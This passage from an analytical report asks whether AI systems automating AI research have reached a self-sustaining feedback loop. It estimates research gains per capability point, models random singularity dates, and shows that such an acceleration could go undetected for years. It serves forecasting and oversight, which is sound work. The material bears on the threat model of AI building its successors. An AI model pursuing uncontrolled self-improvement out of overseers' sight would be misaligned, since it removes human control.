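Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the middle link, which is to multiply the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers by γ, a measure of how many extra copies of an AI researcher one ECI point is worth. In older data, γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend 51 per cent of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even spending the whole budget would fall just short. No company publishes this share, so the 10 per cent in the next table is illustrative.

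| Basis of the estimate | Research gain per ECI point |
|---|---|
| Needed for acceleration | 15% |
| Fourfold gain in total research effort | 9% |
| Twofold gain in total research effort | 4% |
| Fourfold gain in labour, which is a third of effort | 3% |
| 10% of the budget spent on running AI researchers | 1.5–3% |

All these estimates are well below the threshold. But the three based on productivity gains are averages over about a year and a half, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but the gain over the last four would be 17 per cent per point, enough for acceleration. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the score of Opus 4.8. It is therefore weak evidence about the newest models, which matter most.

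### Would faster algorithmic progress change the answer?

The threshold depends on how fast software is improving. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a newer estimate of a tenfold gain each year, which counts improvements at every stage of development. With research effort still tripling, the return to research would be ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent. The estimated 9 per cent would then exceed the threshold, and AI progress would already be accelerating on its own.

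However, a tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with 6.5 ECI points per log unit, because together they imply that better software alone raises the index by 15 points a year. Epoch AI has measured a rise of about 14 points a year in the best score since September 2024. That would leave no contribution from training compute, which has historically grown four- to fivefold a year.

We can instead choose the number of ECI points per log unit to match the measured rise. In the next table, we assume that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

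| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | ECI points per log unit | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 5.4 | 19% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 5.1 | 17% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.7 | 13% |

Faster algorithmic progress still lowers the threshold, but not below 9 per cent. However, few figures exist for training compute since 2024, and its growth may have slowed. If training compute only doubled each year, the requirement in the tenfold row would be 10 per cent per point, which is too close to 9 to support a conclusion.

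Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1 per cent, so the effect of its growth on total effort is unclear. Faster growth in effort would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

### Is progress speeding up?

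Measures of automation rose quickly in 2026. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent in about six months to August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. When Anthropic compared research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked.

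Measures of research speed show smaller gains. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report found that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A speed-up of less than twofold over 16 or more ECI points averages at most 4 per cent per point. The report's finding is better evidence than the staff survey because it covers the pace of research as a whole, but it is still a company's judgement about itself.

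The ECI has risen steadily since 2024, with one disputed exception, Mythos Preview. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Todd, reports that outside estimates put the model on Epoch's existing trend. Anthropic's own version of the index shows about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks. He would watch that version more closely because those skills matter more for starting a feedback loop.

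*Over eight months of progress in two*, another analysis of the jump, suggests that it may come from a larger class of model and so be temporary. Anthropic may also optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones. The technology writer Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert the Mythos score to Epoch's scale and got a less impressive result, but his graph seems to contain at least one wrong score. Naam also thinks the results on OpenAI's real research tasks are flat. Flat scores would be evidence against rapidly improving research skills, though a company could still speed up by giving AI more of the tasks it can already do.

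Chan and colleagues note that the doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from about seven months to about three after 2024. But this faster growth began before anyone had clear evidence that AI was making engineers more productive, so AI research by AI systems is unlikely to have caused it. Reasoning models are a more plausible explanation.

Chan and colleagues say that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold for an explosion. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent support.

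### Why more automation need not mean faster growth

Automating one part of research often exposes another part that limits the pace. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The amount of code also overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But Redwood Research had guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

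As in Jones's model, steady progress requires growing research effort, which in this calibration has to triple each year. If growth in staff and chips slowed to a doubling each year, AI would have to raise research effort by a further 50 per cent every year to keep progress steady. Automation could therefore increase every year without progress accelerating.

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress while outside inputs grow. With a loop strength of 0.56, the same growth in staff and chips would eventually produce software progress 2.3 times as fast as with no loop. Progress would accelerate for some time before reaching that rate, and an observer could easily mistake this for self-sustaining acceleration.

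Forecasts about automation and about acceleration can therefore differ greatly. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60 per cent chance that some AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, the median forecast that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029 was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among people with strong forecasting records. The comparison is loose because the forecasts were made nine months apart.

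### A random date for the singularity

The growth equation gives a single date for a singularity, but discoveries arrive irregularly. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a preprint from October 2026, studied a random version of the equation. Each improvement multiplies software quality, A, by 1 + h. The wait for the next improvement is random, with an average proportional to A^(β−λ). If λ is larger than β, each wait is on average shorter than the last by the factor

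q = (1 + h)^(β−λ)

The time until the singularity is the sum of all the waits. If the first wait averages w months, the singularity arrives after an average of w/(1 − q) months. Randomness does not change the threshold. The singularity is certain to arrive if r is above one and never arrives otherwise.

Li and colleagues used the exponents from Chan and colleagues' 17-month scenario and fixed the initial growth rate at one doubling every 4.5 months. With these values, smooth progress would reach a singularity after 16.7 months.

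| Each improvement multiplies A by | Average date | Range containing 90% of dates | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | almost none |
| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

The date is predictable if progress consists of many small improvements, because short and long waits between them average out, but it depends heavily on chance if progress consists of a few large breakthroughs.

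The uncertainty stays proportional to the time remaining. When each improvement doubles A, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current average doubling time, with a standard deviation of 37 per cent of that average. A government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time must start while the average doubling time is at least 5.6 months. This scenario begins at 4.5 months, so the government would already be too late.

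Not knowing r adds much more uncertainty. Li and colleagues illustrated this with a distribution matching one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, from 0.73 to 2.09. This distribution gives a 74 per cent chance that r is above one. If r is above one, a singularity is certain and the median wait for it is 17 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7 per cent chance that it takes more than ten. Values of r just above one make some waits so long that the average wait is infinite.

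### How soon could anyone detect an acceleration?

Li and colleagues also asked how many improvements an observer must see to tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. They assumed a well-informed observer who sees each improvement as it happens and knows both the starting pace and exactly how strong an acceleration would be. The observer's chance of error must be no more than 5 per cent, whether progress is accelerating or steadily exponential.

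| Each improvement multiplies A by | Improvements needed | Average time to a verdict | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

When each improvement doubles A, the verdict comes at about the time progress becomes ten times as fast as at the start.

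For weak accelerations, the number of improvements needed is approximately 3.2/ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ = (λ − β) ln(1 + h). In the earlier graph example, the elasticities total 1.02, so λ − β is 0.02. The observer would need about 940 improvements of 1 per cent, which amount to 13 doublings, or 55 improvements that each double A. If efficiency triples each year, even 13 doublings take about eight years. A loop could therefore be slightly above the threshold for years without anyone being able to tell from the pace of progress.

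Real observers know much less. If they don't know the starting pace, they probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. If they don't know how strong the acceleration would be, no test with a fixed number of observations can guarantee a low error rate. They also have to work out when the acceleration began, and they see only occasional model releases and noisy benchmark scores, not every improvement.

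The model assumes that improvements are independent and always positive, keeps the exponents constant, and leaves out shortages of compute and data. A chip shortage that delayed many projects at once would make the date less predictable than the table suggests, while a regular release schedule could make it more predictable. The results depend largely on the value of h, which nobody has measured. The calculations also use a λ of 1.40, which is probably too high. Li and colleagues say their dates are illustrations, not forecasts.

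The detection results are still useful because they show that detection may take a long time even for an observer with unrealistically good data. But the observer in the model sees only the timing of improvements, while an AI company can also measure its feedback loop directly.

### What AI companies could measure

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish, and CSET considers the existing evidence insufficient. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardised reports. For the calibration, the most useful figures would be these:

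- **Spending shares.** The breakdown of research budgets that Chan and colleagues ask for would be more useful if it also showed how fast each part grows. The largest gap is the share spent on running AI researchers. Total spending would also help if companies adjusted it for the falling price of compute.
- **Efficiency growth.** Training compute for models released since 2024 would help to show whether efficiency is growing threefold or tenfold a year. Measurements at several model sizes would show how much of the gain is available without larger training runs.
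- **The research gain from one model to the next.** Most studies compare people using AI with people working without it. The calibration needs a comparison between an older model and a newer one.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how researchers divide their time and what share of spending goes to capital rather than labour. These figures could show, for example, that researchers are moving from writing code to reviewing it, which would help locate the next bottleneck.

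A randomised trial would be the best way to measure the research gain. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are probably too similar, but models four ECI points apart would be easier to compare. The newer model would make research 85 per cent more productive at the threshold, but about 41 per cent more productive if the gain were 9 per cent per point. The trial would have to count research results, such as reductions in training compute, instead of lines of code. A clear result would show whether the loop was above the threshold at that time, but Ord's theorem implies that it could not establish that a singularity is coming. Companies would need to repeat the trial with each new generation of models, because the gain per point may be rising.
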